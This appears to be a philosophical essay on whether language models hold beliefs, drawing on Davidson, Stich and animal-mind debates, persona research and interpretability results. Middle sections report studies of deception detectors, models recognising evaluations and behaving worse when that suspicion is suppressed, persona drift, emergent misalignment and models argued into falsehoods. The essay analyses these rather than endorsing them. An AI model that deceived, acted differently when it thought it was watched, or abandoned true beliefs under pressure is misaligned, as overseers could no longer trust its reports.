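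Sutradhar and Roger's warning also applies to tests of coherence. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that developers could use guaranteed betting profits as a training signal to teach models to give coherent forecasts. This would make the forecasts more useful. The model might form a more coherent view of the world, or it might only learn to make its answers agree on the kinds of questions covered in training. To find out which, an interpreter would have to test connections that training had not rewarded, such as whether a model that gives coherent odds on a bridge collapsing also takes those odds into account when it routes lorries.

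## Whose beliefs they are when a model plays many characters

Davidson's interpreter can learn what the grandmother means because the same woman comes to the window every morning. An interpreter of a language model may not have such a constant speaker. Suppose the haulage firm's chatbot says the bridge's limit is 18 tonnes. Someone then adds a sentence to its prompt telling it to speak as the engineer who built the bridge and never admits a weakness in it, and the chatbot says the limit is 40 tonnes. The weights haven't changed. The interpreter has to work out whether the chatbot has changed its mind or is voicing a character whose claims nobody believes.

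Congdon thinks it counts against talk of quasi-beliefs that one prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain with the opposite opinions. He argues that we are then describing a prediction that depends heavily on context, rather than a psychological state. But an actress playing Lady Macbeth says things on stage that she would deny in the dressing room, and we don't conclude that she has no beliefs. We can separate her beliefs from her character's because we know who is acting. To do the same for a model, an interpreter has to decide what the beliefs would belong to.

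### Weights, conversations and characters

Hundreds of people have written to Chalmers about an entity, which he calls Aura, that seemed to emerge from their long conversations with a language model and to have its own beliefs and projects. He asks what these people were talking to. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he is looking for a single system that actually does the processing and lasts through the conversation, with coherent beliefs that match the ones it seems to have.

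The weights fit these standards poorly. They don't change during a conversation, so they can't learn at noon that the bridge has closed, and they produce a cautious inspector for one user and a conspiracy theorist for the next. The hardware fits no better, since a provider may process a user's first message in New York and her second in Texas, while a single processor works on many people's conversations at once. Chalmers chooses what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far. He therefore describes the things we talk to as virtual entities bound to threads of memory, which means that a thousand drivers asking about the bridge are talking to a thousand different entities.

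A thread continues even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think that this stretches one believer over two. While a model processes a text, it stores some of its activations for every token and draws on them later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on

8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

separate links, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of what they carry looks like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", its activations represented "rabbit" before it had written a word of the next line, which began "His hunger". A second model that took over at that point would get the words without the stored activations, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession.

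The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any believer persists through a conversation, even when the model stays the same. He thinks only the transcript and the fixed weights connect one step to the next, and that this connection is too weak. Stored activations also link the steps, but the transcript and weights already determine nearly everything they carry. When a conversation moves to a new server running the same model, the server usually rebuilds the activations from the transcript, and they come out almost identical. They are therefore a weaker objection to Birch than they seem. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* contrasts Birch's view with that of Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is overlapping chains of memories, intentions and traits, whatever causes them. An interpreter can leave that dispute open, because she needs only some assurance that what she learns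 at one point in a conversation will still hold a few minutes later.

Even that can fail, because the character may change partway through. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. As one model drifted into talking like Aura, its activations moved steadily away from the teacher and librarian end. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move, the model stopped talking like Aura.

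Beckmann and Butlin then tried to change the character without changing the conversation's text. They took a long Aura conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B and shifted only the stored activations for the model's own earlier words, by about 15% towards the assistant's end. When they asked each version ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a ghost in the machine, and the edited one always called itself a language model. Beckmann and Butlin treat the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a character lasts from one turn to the next partly because the model attends to its own past activations.

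On one view, each stretch of a conversation in a single stable character is a separate mind. On another, the mind is the machinery that produces a character wherever it appears, so a user who lost her account and brought the character Aura back in a new conversation would have found the same Aura. The second view has the awkward consequence that if two users told two Auras contradictory things at the same moment, a single mind would believe both.

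Different beliefs can belong to different candidates, and an interpreter can assign each belief by finding out how widely it holds. Suppose the chatbot gives 18 tonnes in new conversations, in other languages and in most of the characters it plays, and its activations mark 18 tonnes as true even while the proud engineer is claiming 40. That is good evidence that the model as a whole believes it. If a driver mentions that the bridge has closed, and the chatbot reroutes her but keeps sending other drivers across, the belief that it has closed belongs to her conversation. A belief belongs to the trained assistant if it reappears unprompted across conversations and disappears when the model drops that character. The belief that it is an AI whose job is to help might be an example. The proud engineer is the hardest case. He believes the 40-tonne figure only if it affects more than his lines, for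 example if he plans a crossing around it and the model's activations change to mark it as true.

### Playing a part and being one

Murray Shanahan has an influential account of models as actors. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he is wary of taking talk of a simple chatbot's beliefs literally, but says we can usefully think of the chatbot as role-playing an entity with beliefs. In this account, the underlying model is a simulator, and the characters it produces are simulacra. Many characters may fit the text so far, and Shanahan describes the simulator as generating a set of them "in superposition".

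He and two colleagues illustrated the idea in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If she reruns that last step, it may name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. An interpreter who asks only once could easily attribute a belief that the next run would contradict. A model that first writes the object down in its hidden reasoning, however, has settled on one.

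The comparison with acting raises the question of whether there is an actor. Anthropic's 2026 post on what it calls the persona selection model, the idea that training selects a character from the many a model can play, contrasts two pictures. In one, the network is a monster that wears the assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. In the other, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the assistant is a person inside it. Anthropic is unsure how completely its theory explains what assistants do. If the second picture is right, there is no actor behind the assistant to whom its words could belong. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes that many of the striking phrases in his philosophical conversations with chatbots turned up nowhere in a Google search, so if those words aren't the models' own, it is unclear whose they are.

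*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes Chalmers's claim that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, replied with a transcript in which a model answers as John F. Kennedy and says he was born in 1917. It would be odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy, and Lindsey asks what makes the assistant different. The essay answers that Kennedy is a bad description of the system producing his lines, and that the system could discover this. For example, it can't sign a cheque, as Kennedy could, and it knows every common programming language, which he didn't. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant, however, will find users, files and programs much as it expects.

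This is a good reason to treat the assistant's beliefs about itself as more than role-play. It is a weaker reason to treat its beliefs about bridges that way, since a Kennedy who was wrong about his own identity could still be right about their weight limits. *Fictionalism about Personas* rejects Chalmers's position and treats characters, including the assistant, as fictions that the model generates, but accepts that everyday psychology predicts what models do. Interpretivists will find it hard to accept both claims, because they think such predictive success is enough for belief.

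Experiments suggest that taking on some characters changes a model more than taking on others. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Sturgeon and colleagues found in 2026 that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact, whether the role came from a prompt or from finetuning. But training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general, and in such models the representations of truth changed more broadly, as did the reasoning that followed from them. Other researchers found a similar difference in behaviour. An assistant playing the wizard Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which they had induced the character more deeply did not.

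A conversation can also change what a model represents as true without anyone assigning it a role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen and colleagues found that statements a model represented as non-factual at the start could be represented as factual within a few turns, and vice versa. These changes affected information relevant to the conversation and mostly left general information alone. Pushing the activations along the same direction could also have very different effects early and late in a conversation. A truth probe that works on isolated sentences therefore may not work later in a conversation.

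### Gemini, told that it is Qwen

These difficulties matter most to people who want to catch a model lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a lie detector requires examples that are clearly lies. Researchers often produce these by asking a model a question in a neutral setting, asking it again under pressure, and labelling a contrary answer as deceptive. The label is correct only if the model still believes its first answer in the second setting. But the model may be playing a character, or the new setting may have changed its belief.

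One widely used set of tests casts the model as an agent guarding documents beneath the White House. There has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that it was, which the test's rules would count as dishonest. But Gemini also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than lying. When Smith and colleagues followed prompts from this set by telling the model that it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself, it almost always said that it came from Google.

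A prompt that simply informed Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, gave a different result. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen. Without such a prompt it identifies itself as Gemini, so the usual procedure would label the answer a lie. If the answer were role play, permission to stop should have ended it, as it did with the secret agent, but Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen. If Gemini were only following its instructions literally, it should have kept other assigned identities just as firmly, but it dropped the part on request when the prompt asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen, or to be someone obviously fictional. It stopped identifying itself as Qwen when given convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or prompts designed to override its instructions.

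Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. This is plausible, because a model has few other clues to its own name, and most of the models they asked judged such prompts realistic. But as Smith and colleagues recognise, a model determined to lie would also keep up the story when invited to stop. Questioning is a good way to find out what a model believes unless the model has a reason to deceive, in which case the interpreter has to rely on how it behaves elsewhere. A probe could help then, if it had already proved reliable on questions of identity in long conversations.

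An interpreter has less evidence about a language model's beliefs than a biologist has about a hungry dog's. The biologist can be fairly sure that the dog wants the food and can use that to infer its beliefs, but nobody can be that sure what a language model wants. A model that only talks also gives us no conduct to compare with its words, so when it contradicts itself, we have two statements and no obvious way to tell which one it believes. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, whose actions can contradict their words.

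Even a motive that seems clear can be misread. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plans. Someone who meant to deceive him would not have told him so. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably caught between refusing and obeying the instruction to give one letter, though they say it may have wanted to deceive him and done so poorly.

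### When a model recognises a test

The White House scenario is also weak because it looks like a test. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing, but were much more willing to accept prompts that real users had written. When asked to guess the author's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI safety researcher or engineer for the test prompts, but rarely for the real ones. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so these answers don't prove that a model doubts a scenario while acting in it. Claude's activations during the blackmail test are better evidence, because they showed suspicion that Claude didn't express. Models sometimes behaved worse when researchers suppressed such signs of suspicion.

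People also behave differently when someone is studying them. Hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an auditor. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect, and they deal with it by observing people discreetly or by staying until everyone stops noticing them. Researchers can similarly study records of a model's ordinary use or make their tests more realistic. Waiting for the model to get used to them doesn't work if it has no memory of earlier conversations.

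A model that takes a prompt for a test may conclude that everything in the prompt is invented, whereas a nurse who notices an auditor has a new reason to wash her hands but keeps the same beliefs about germs. If the prompt contains a bridge's inspection report and the model says the bridge is safe, it may be trying to make a good impression, or it may be treating the bridge as fictional. In the second case, its answer is no evidence of what it would believe about a real bridge with the same report.

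### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

A believer might change character often and still keep a few convictions. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for such convictions in language models. They call a belief core if so much else depends on it that giving it up would force wide changes. They chose five candidates: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4.

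Sokol and colleagues then tried to talk the models out of these claims without offering evidence against them. In some prompts they appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user over its training data. In others they argued that a model can't check its data and so can't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised its style of arguing. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement. All eight models they tested in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the eight successors they tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way later, after conceding that they couldn't validate their own reasoning and then accepting that they therefore couldn't reject the false claim.

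A person might well admit that she can't answer the sceptic and still believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol and colleagues expect this of most people, but they didn't test any. They also counted a model as giving way if it did so in just one of five runs, and they didn't test less central beliefs for comparison. The results therefore show that these beliefs could be shaken, but not whether they were better protected than others. Newer models may also do better.

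It is also unclear whether the model itself gave way or only a character it was playing. One DeepSeek model, when the user asked it to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data, replied that there was nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth was flat. This reads like a scene from a play, much as Gemini's secret agent did. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that the model marked as hypothetical, but they accept that some of the rest could be unmarked pretence. Every run began with a fresh conversation in which the same model rejected the falsehood. If anything stopped believing in a round Earth, it was that conversation or a character in it, because the weights went on producing the right answer for everyone else.

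### Is human belief any less divided?

People are also inconsistent from one setting to another. Lewis wrote that he once believed Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions and never all three at once. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that to predict what someone will do, we have to specify both what information she has and which of it is available to her for which purpose. For example, a person may fail to think of any English word that ends in "mt" but see at once that "dreamt" does.

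On this view, everyone's web of beliefs is fragmented, and a model whose answers depend on the prompt is an extreme case. Much of the evidence fits this view. Lampinen and colleagues found that most general information stayed the same in the conversations that changed everything else, and a person can likewise be firm about arithmetic but easily swayed about her neighbours. If we measured only how often someone or something gives the same answer in different settings, people and models would fall on one scale, and on some topics a good model might be more consistent than a forgetful person.

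The comparison is weaker when it comes to correcting contradictions. Once Lewis had put his three beliefs together, he corrected them, and whenever he used the map after that, he took the street and the railway both to run roughly north-east to south-west. A chatbot can make the same correction when a user points out a contradiction, but the correction normally lasts only as long as that conversation. A person with severe amnesia also loses each correction, and we don't deny that she has beliefs. But she is only ever in one conversation at a time, whereas a chatbot may be making the same mistake in a thousand others. Shared notes and further training can spread the correction, so the difference depends partly on how people build and run the system. If the council lowers the limit on the bridge, the haulage firm can tell a driver once, but it has to make the new limit available to the chatbot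 in every conversation.

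## What the debate about animal belief shows

A forgetful driver and an erratic chatbot can both say what a bridge is for, but a dog can't. If a dog has beliefs at all, they must fit together very differently from ours. Philosophers were arguing about animal belief long before there were chatbots, often using an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this. It paws at the trunk of the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right.

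### Davidson's argument

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson adds that the oak is the oldest tree in view, and asks whether the dog believes that the cat is in the oldest tree. The question would have an answer if it were about a person. A neighbour may believe that the cat is in the oak without knowing which tree is the oldest. It is then true that she believes the cat is in the oak, but false that she believes it is in the oldest tree, even though both descriptions pick out the same tree. Davidson treats this feature, which philosophers call opacity, as a sign that we are talking about beliefs. He finds it hard even to make sense of the question about the dog.

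He also doubts that the dog can believe of anything that it is a tree. People who believe this also believe that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson doesn't think there is a fixed list, but without many such beliefs he sees no reason to call a belief one about trees, just as Mrs T's last sentence no longer seemed to be about an assassination. Together with his earlier essay *Thought and Talk*, this gives an argument with five premises:

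1. A creature believes that the cat went up the oak only if it has many other beliefs, most of them true, about cats, trees and much else.
2. Nothing that a dog does gives us good reason to think that it has all these other beliefs.
3. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
4. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.
5. Dogs have no language.

The first two premises count against attributing this particular belief to the dog, but Davidson admits that such points show only that there probably can't be much thought without language. The other three are meant to show that the dog has no beliefs at all. It would then have no desires or hopes either, since Davidson holds that these depend on beliefs.

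Davidson uses surprise to argue that a believer needs the concept of belief. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you could lose one belief and gain another without being surprised. To be surprised, according to Davidson, you have to realise that what you believed was false, which is a belief about a belief. He thinks a creature needs many beliefs to have any, and that a creature with that many must be able to be surprised in this way.

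The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* notes that Davidson's reason for thinking that the concept of belief requires language is more speculative. To understand what a belief is, a creature has to grasp that it may be wrong about the world. Davidson thinks it can get this idea only by comparing its own responses with someone else's. When one person points at a bird and asks what it is, and another says "A cormorant", both are responding to the bird and to each other. Davidson says that without a second person, nothing would make a response right or wrong.

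One objection is that we predict dogs very successfully by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Davidson accepts this, but imagines someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles watching one follow an aeroplane. Her best explanation may be that the missile wants to destroy the aeroplane. She would be justified but wrong, since the missile moves as it does only because its designers had that desire. Davidson concedes that a dog's behaviour is much more like ours than a missile's is, and that we often have no better way to explain it. This weakens the comparison a good deal. We know the onlooker is wrong about the missile because we have a better explanation, but we don't have one for the dog. Dennett would therefore say that the dog has beliefs.

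In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies asks why an interpretivist should treat speech as special. Davidson would attribute beliefs to a silent person because of what she does, and an interpreter could make sense of much of what dogs do in the same way.

### Surprise without words

Davidson's appeal to surprise makes behaviour relevant again. He discusses a story by the philosopher Donald Weiss about Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and never learns a language. Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but it is no softer than when it was cold. He tries again more carefully, paces about, and then sits still for fifteen minutes. Suddenly he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and succeeds. Davidson thinks Weiss's description assumes too much, but he agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he has beliefs and can reflect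 on them.

Roskies replies that creatures without language do seem to be surprised. In an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-old babies watched one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two.

A baby might look longer without realising that it had been mistaken. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has suggested that a mechanism in the head could detect that "there is a coin in my pocket" conflicts with "there is no coin in my pocket", then widen the eyes and direct attention to the pocket. The mechanism would respond to what the creature believes without representing that the creature believes it. If Wynn's babies were like this, they wouldn't show that someone can have the concept of belief without language. But they also wouldn't need the concept to have beliefs, or to be surprised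 when one turned out to be false. Davidson needs a form of surprise that every believer is capable of and that only language makes possible, and it is doubtful that there is one.

The phrase "concept of belief" causes similar trouble. Psychologists often test for this concept by asking children about someone who has a false belief. Most researchers think children pass at about four, but two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. Some studies suggest that babies pass a nonverbal version of the test. Roskies points out that if these studies are right, the concept of belief doesn't require language.

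### Stich's dog and the missing sentence

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, agrees with Davidson that a belief's content depends on the beliefs around it, but he doesn't conclude that animals have no beliefs. In his example, a dog named Fido watches his master bury a bone, then goes out and paws at the spot. The everyday explanation is that Fido wants the bone and believes it is there. If a man saw his wife put beer in the refrigerator and then went to it, we would explain his behavior in the same way. Stich thinks people and dogs are so closely related that it would be hard to believe such explanations work for us but fail for them.

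But it is hard to say what Fido believes. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in a middle-ear bone or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he can't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in flavoured soy protein. Nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant about bones and could never learn better, we wouldn't say he believed there was a bone in the yard.

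Davidson requires most of a creature's beliefs to be true, whereas Stich requires them to be like ours. On Stich's account, even if Fido has no false beliefs about bones, our word "bone" misdescribes what he thinks if he lacks most of the beliefs we connect with the word. The difficulty comes from how much Fido differs from his interpreter, so another dog might not have it, if dogs could interpret anyone.

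The philosopher David Armstrong hoped to avoid the problem by describing animals' beliefs from outside. When we say that a dog believes his master is at the door, Armstrong thought, we mean that the dog has some idea of his own that picks out his master, another that picks out the door, and a third that applies to roughly the cases where we would use "at". We leave open how the dog thinks of his master, the door, or the relation between them. Armstrong allowed that animal psychologists might need generations to find out.

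Stich replies that all this work would never produce the missing sentence. Suppose the psychologists discovered exactly which objects set off Fido's interest in bones:

x counts as a "bone" for Fido ⇔ x has P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ

Each P is a precise property of shape, chemistry or texture. We couldn't say that Fido believes there is something with properties P₁ to Pₙ in front of him, because only someone who knew a good deal of geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. The psychologists would know what Fido's concept applies to, but "bone" would still be the wrong word for it.

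Stich concludes that our ordinary idea of belief combines two features that usually go together. A belief interacts with perceptions, desires and other beliefs to produce behaviour, and it has a content that we can state. In an animal, or in a machine built differently from us, a state might help produce behaviour in this way without having a content that we can state.

If we call such a state a belief, we have to accept beliefs that we have no obvious way to count as true or false. If we don't, we may also have to deny beliefs to ancient people with a very strange picture of the world, and to a scientist of the distant future explaining a theory unlike any we know. Stich finds that perverse. His final answer on whether animals have beliefs, adapted from his young son, is "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thinks our concept of belief doesn't settle the question.

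### Smaller webs and rougher sentences

A web of beliefs may not have to be large. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have an island of practical rationality, where it has reasons for what it does in one setting, such as dealing with other members of its group, but can't use them in any other. She accepts that these reasons must be connected with one another and that the animal must be able to make mistakes, but she doesn't think either condition requires it to reason about everything. Malcolm's dog seems to meet both conditions. It connects where the cat was running with where to bark, it would presumably leave the oak if the cat appeared on the fence, and it is mistaken about which tree the cat climbed.

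Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, answer Stich by pointing out that we describe one another's beliefs only roughly. They borrow an example from Schwitzgebel, in which a boy called Davy comes home in tears after his first day with a new teacher. His mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms Sanchez is too strict. Davy may not know the teacher's name, but the report explains why he is crying. A three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow can't define "uncle", but her belief explains why she has started painting him a picture. Her parents allow for her age without thinking about it, and Starzak and Newen think we can allow for a dog's abilities in the same way. They also mention philosophers, such as Hans-Johann Glock, who hold that a belief needn't be made up of concepts. If they are right, Fido's ignorance about bones matters less.

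This is a good answer if the purpose of attributing a belief is to explain what someone does. It doesn't give Stich the exact sentence he was looking for, and Starzak and Newen accept that we may never have one. The answer also works only as well as we know the creature, and we know something about three-year-olds from having been three ourselves.

### What an animal can do with what it knows

Starzak and Newen think we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what those beliefs are. Their test is whether it can use the same information for different purposes. If Harry believes the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. Certain ants carry a dead nestmate out of the nest when they smell oleic acid on it, but they don't use the smell for anything else.

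The piping plover is less straightforward because its behaviour looks like a plan based on a belief about what a predator will think. When a predator walks towards its nest, the bird pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then takes off. Plovers even learn that particular people are harmless, but Starzak and Newen don't count this knowledge as a belief because it only affects whether the bird performs the same display.

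What vervet monkeys know about one another is more like belief than what they know about predators. They respond to eagles, snakes and leopards with a different kind of escape for each, but they use what they know about relationships within the group in many ways. An interpreter who followed Dennett would probably agree. A short list pairing each predator with an escape predicts how the monkeys respond to predators, so attributing beliefs adds little, but no such list would cover how they deal with one another.

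Rats provide a more demanding test. Starzak and Newen describe experiments in which rats searched a maze with eight arms for ordinary food and chocolate at different times of day. The rats could learn that if they found ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, there would be chocolate in arm 7 at midday. To use this rule, a rat has to combine the kind of food, the place and the time, and base what it expects at midday on what it found in the morning. Crystal and colleagues reported in 2013 that rats could also treat the maze as two separate systems of three arms each and ignore the other two arms.

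A single run to arm 7 wouldn't be much evidence of belief. Earlier research had found that some rats find their way by landmarks and others by a fixed routine, using different parts of the brain, and both kinds could easily end up in the same place. The evidence for belief is that the rats changed what they did when the food or the arrangement of the maze changed. This is a small web of the kind Hurley describes, and it counts against Davidson's view that a creature without language has no beliefs. It doesn't solve Stich's problem, because the word "chocolate" is ours, and the rat can tell the two foods apart and use the difference without knowing anything about cocoa.

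The test gives answers in degrees, so it may attribute beliefs to more animals than some people would like. Researchers trained honeybees to choose the corridor whose colour matched the room they had just flown through, and the bees went on to match smells in the same way. Starzak and Newen are willing to describe even the bees' waggle dance, which tells other bees where food is, in terms of belief in a weak sense. They consider it an advantage that the test doesn't give a yes-or-no answer about whether a bee really believes something, though anyone who wants such an answer will find this unsatisfying.

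### Three reasons why an interpreter may fail

An interpreter may be unable to say what an animal believes because it has no beliefs. The missile clearly has none, and the plover may have none about predators. Attributing beliefs to something that has none may still help her predict what it does in familiar situations, but she will go wrong in new ones, where she expects it to adapt and it repeats its routine. She needs a simpler explanation of its behavior, and looking for a better sentence to express the supposed belief would waste effort.

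Or the animal may have beliefs that no human sentence expresses. If Fido has such beliefs, research can still show what he will dig up and what he will ignore. But an interpreter may take the human sentence closest to his belief literally and mistakenly rely on what follows from it. If she thinks Fido believes that there is a bone in the yard, in exactly our sense of "bone", she may expect him to lose interest when she shows him that it is plastic.

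The third possibility is that the animal has a belief we could express, but the evidence is too thin for us to say which. Armstrong thought this was true of dogs, and that more research would show us what they believe. It's easy to mistake thin evidence for a lack of ability. According to the magazine Asterisk, scientists once thought gibbons didn't use tools, because the gibbons ignored the ones that experimenters put on the ground in front of them. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly adapted for picking things up off the ground. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

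An interpretivist about belief may find it hard to distinguish these possibilities. If an animal believes only what the best interpretation attributes to it, and the best interpreter can't complete the sentence "It believes that …", the interpretivist may conclude that the animal believes nothing. Some critics, including John Searle, have accused Davidson of inferring in this way that a dog doesn't think from our inability to establish what it thinks. Davidson denied relying on any such principle. An interpretivist can also resist the conclusion by allowing interpretations that aren't sentences. A full account of what a rat would do after each discovery in the maze, given each thing it might want, seems to be an interpretation of the rat, even if "chocolate" is only a convenient label in it.

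### Language without a shared way of life

Unlike Malcolm's dog, a language model can say that trees need water and that cats climb them, and it can usually draw the obvious conclusions. Davidson dismissed the dog's beliefs because it gave no sign of the surrounding ones, and an interpreter can't dismiss the model's beliefs for that reason. Davidson left open whether only their origin prevents computers from being rational. But language, as he understood it, involves interpreting other people who are responding to the same world, and a chatbot that receives only text can't see the cormorant. A chatbot with a camera comes closer to what he had in mind when it discusses a crack in the bridge that it and the driver can both see.

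When we use our own sentences to describe beliefs, a poor fit is harder to notice with a model than with a dog. Fido never says "bone", so we easily remember that the word is ours. A chatbot says "bridge" and "safe" just as we do because it learned from our sentences, whether or not its internal states are organised like ours. It has never crossed a bridge or been afraid of falling off one. As Asterisk points out, models share less evolutionary heritage with us than even bees and octopuses do, because they share none. We can make allowances for a three-year-old from memory, but we need research to learn what allowances to make for a model, including whether it uses concepts for which we have no words.

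There is far more evidence about a model than about a dog, but most of it consists of answers to people's questions, which can mislead. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof, until an investigation showed that he was reading the questioner's face and posture. Developers train chatbots to please users, and the chatbots are good at picking up what a user expects, so a thousand reassuring answers about a bridge may be weaker evidence than one well-designed experiment. The haulage firm could run something like the rat experiment on its agent by changing the morning inspection report and seeing which of the midday routes change.

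## Models whose inferences and concepts differ from ours

If the haulage firm runs that experiment and only the routes that depend on the inspected bridge change, it has good evidence that its agent connects bridges with routes much as a dispatcher would. But a dispatcher makes many other connections that nobody thinks to test. A dispatcher who knows that an engineer called Marsh designed Mill Bridge can answer both "Who designed Mill Bridge?" and "What did Marsh design?" A language model may be able to answer only one. It may also sort bridges into kinds for which the dispatcher has no word.

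### Facts that a model knows in only one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the first problem in *The Reversal Curse*. GPT-4 correctly answered questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", 79% of the time. It correctly answered the reverse questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", only 33% of the time, although the same fact answers both. The web has far more pages about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which might explain the gap, so they also trained models on invented facts. When the training sentences gave an invented person's name before his description, a model given the description was no more likely to produce his name than a random name.

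The way models learn makes this less surprising. Training on "The designer of Mill Bridge was Marsh" raises

P("Marsh" | "The designer of Mill Bridge was")

but does nothing directly to raise

P("Mill Bridge" | "Marsh was the designer of")

Chalmers describes a similar gap in models that researchers have edited. In 2022, Meng and colleagues altered the weights of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model would advise people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when others gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

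The 2023 scores are weak evidence about today's models. Even in 2023, a model could usually reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt. In 2024, researchers at Meta removed much of the gap by also training on text in reverse order. A model with web search can also look the answer up. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a useful test, because so many articles about the finding state the fact in both directions. But most language models still learn by predicting the next token, so an interpreter shouldn't assume that a model can recall a rarely mentioned fact in both directions.

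Suppose a model can name Marsh as the designer of a bridge but can't name the bridge when asked what Marsh designed. It would be odd to deny that the model believes Marsh designed the bridge, since it says so and may use the information elsewhere. It also doesn't contradict itself, because it never says that Marsh designed nothing. Elga and Rayo's suggestion works well here. An interpreter can record what the model believes, along with which questions make that information available. People need such notes too, but a person who has learned who someone's mother is rarely has to be taught separately whose mother that woman is. An interpreter regularly relies on this with people, but may have to check it with a model.

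### Saying that bananas are yellow and checking it

In people, believing something is closely linked to holding true the sentence that expresses it, so Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker holds true. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Claude uses different internal parts for the fact that bananas are yellow and for the truth of the statement "Bananas are yellow." The original experiment, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), is narrower than that article suggests.

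Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to the statement that a banana's colour is yellow. It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red" it answered no. They had expected the model to work out first that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the statement, but they found no clear evidence of the first step. Instead, certain attention heads, which are components that carry information from one token to another, compared the colour with the banana directly. One set, which the researchers called concordance heads, became active when the two matched, and another set, which they called discordance heads, became active when the two clashed.

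To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened the representation of "yellow" that reached these heads and added one of "red". The model's answer changed from yes to no, although the prompt still contained "yellow". Altering one head's output could be enough to change the answer. The same heads also helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, there was no clear sign that the model did the sum first, and it seemed instead to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart.

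The experiment shows how one model checked a few statements. It didn't trace what happens when someone asks the model what colour bananas are, and Kamath and colleagues rely partly on other research when they conclude that models have distinct mechanisms for computing answers and for checking them. People can also sometimes check an answer without computing it. As the researchers point out, anyone can see that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331 without working it out.

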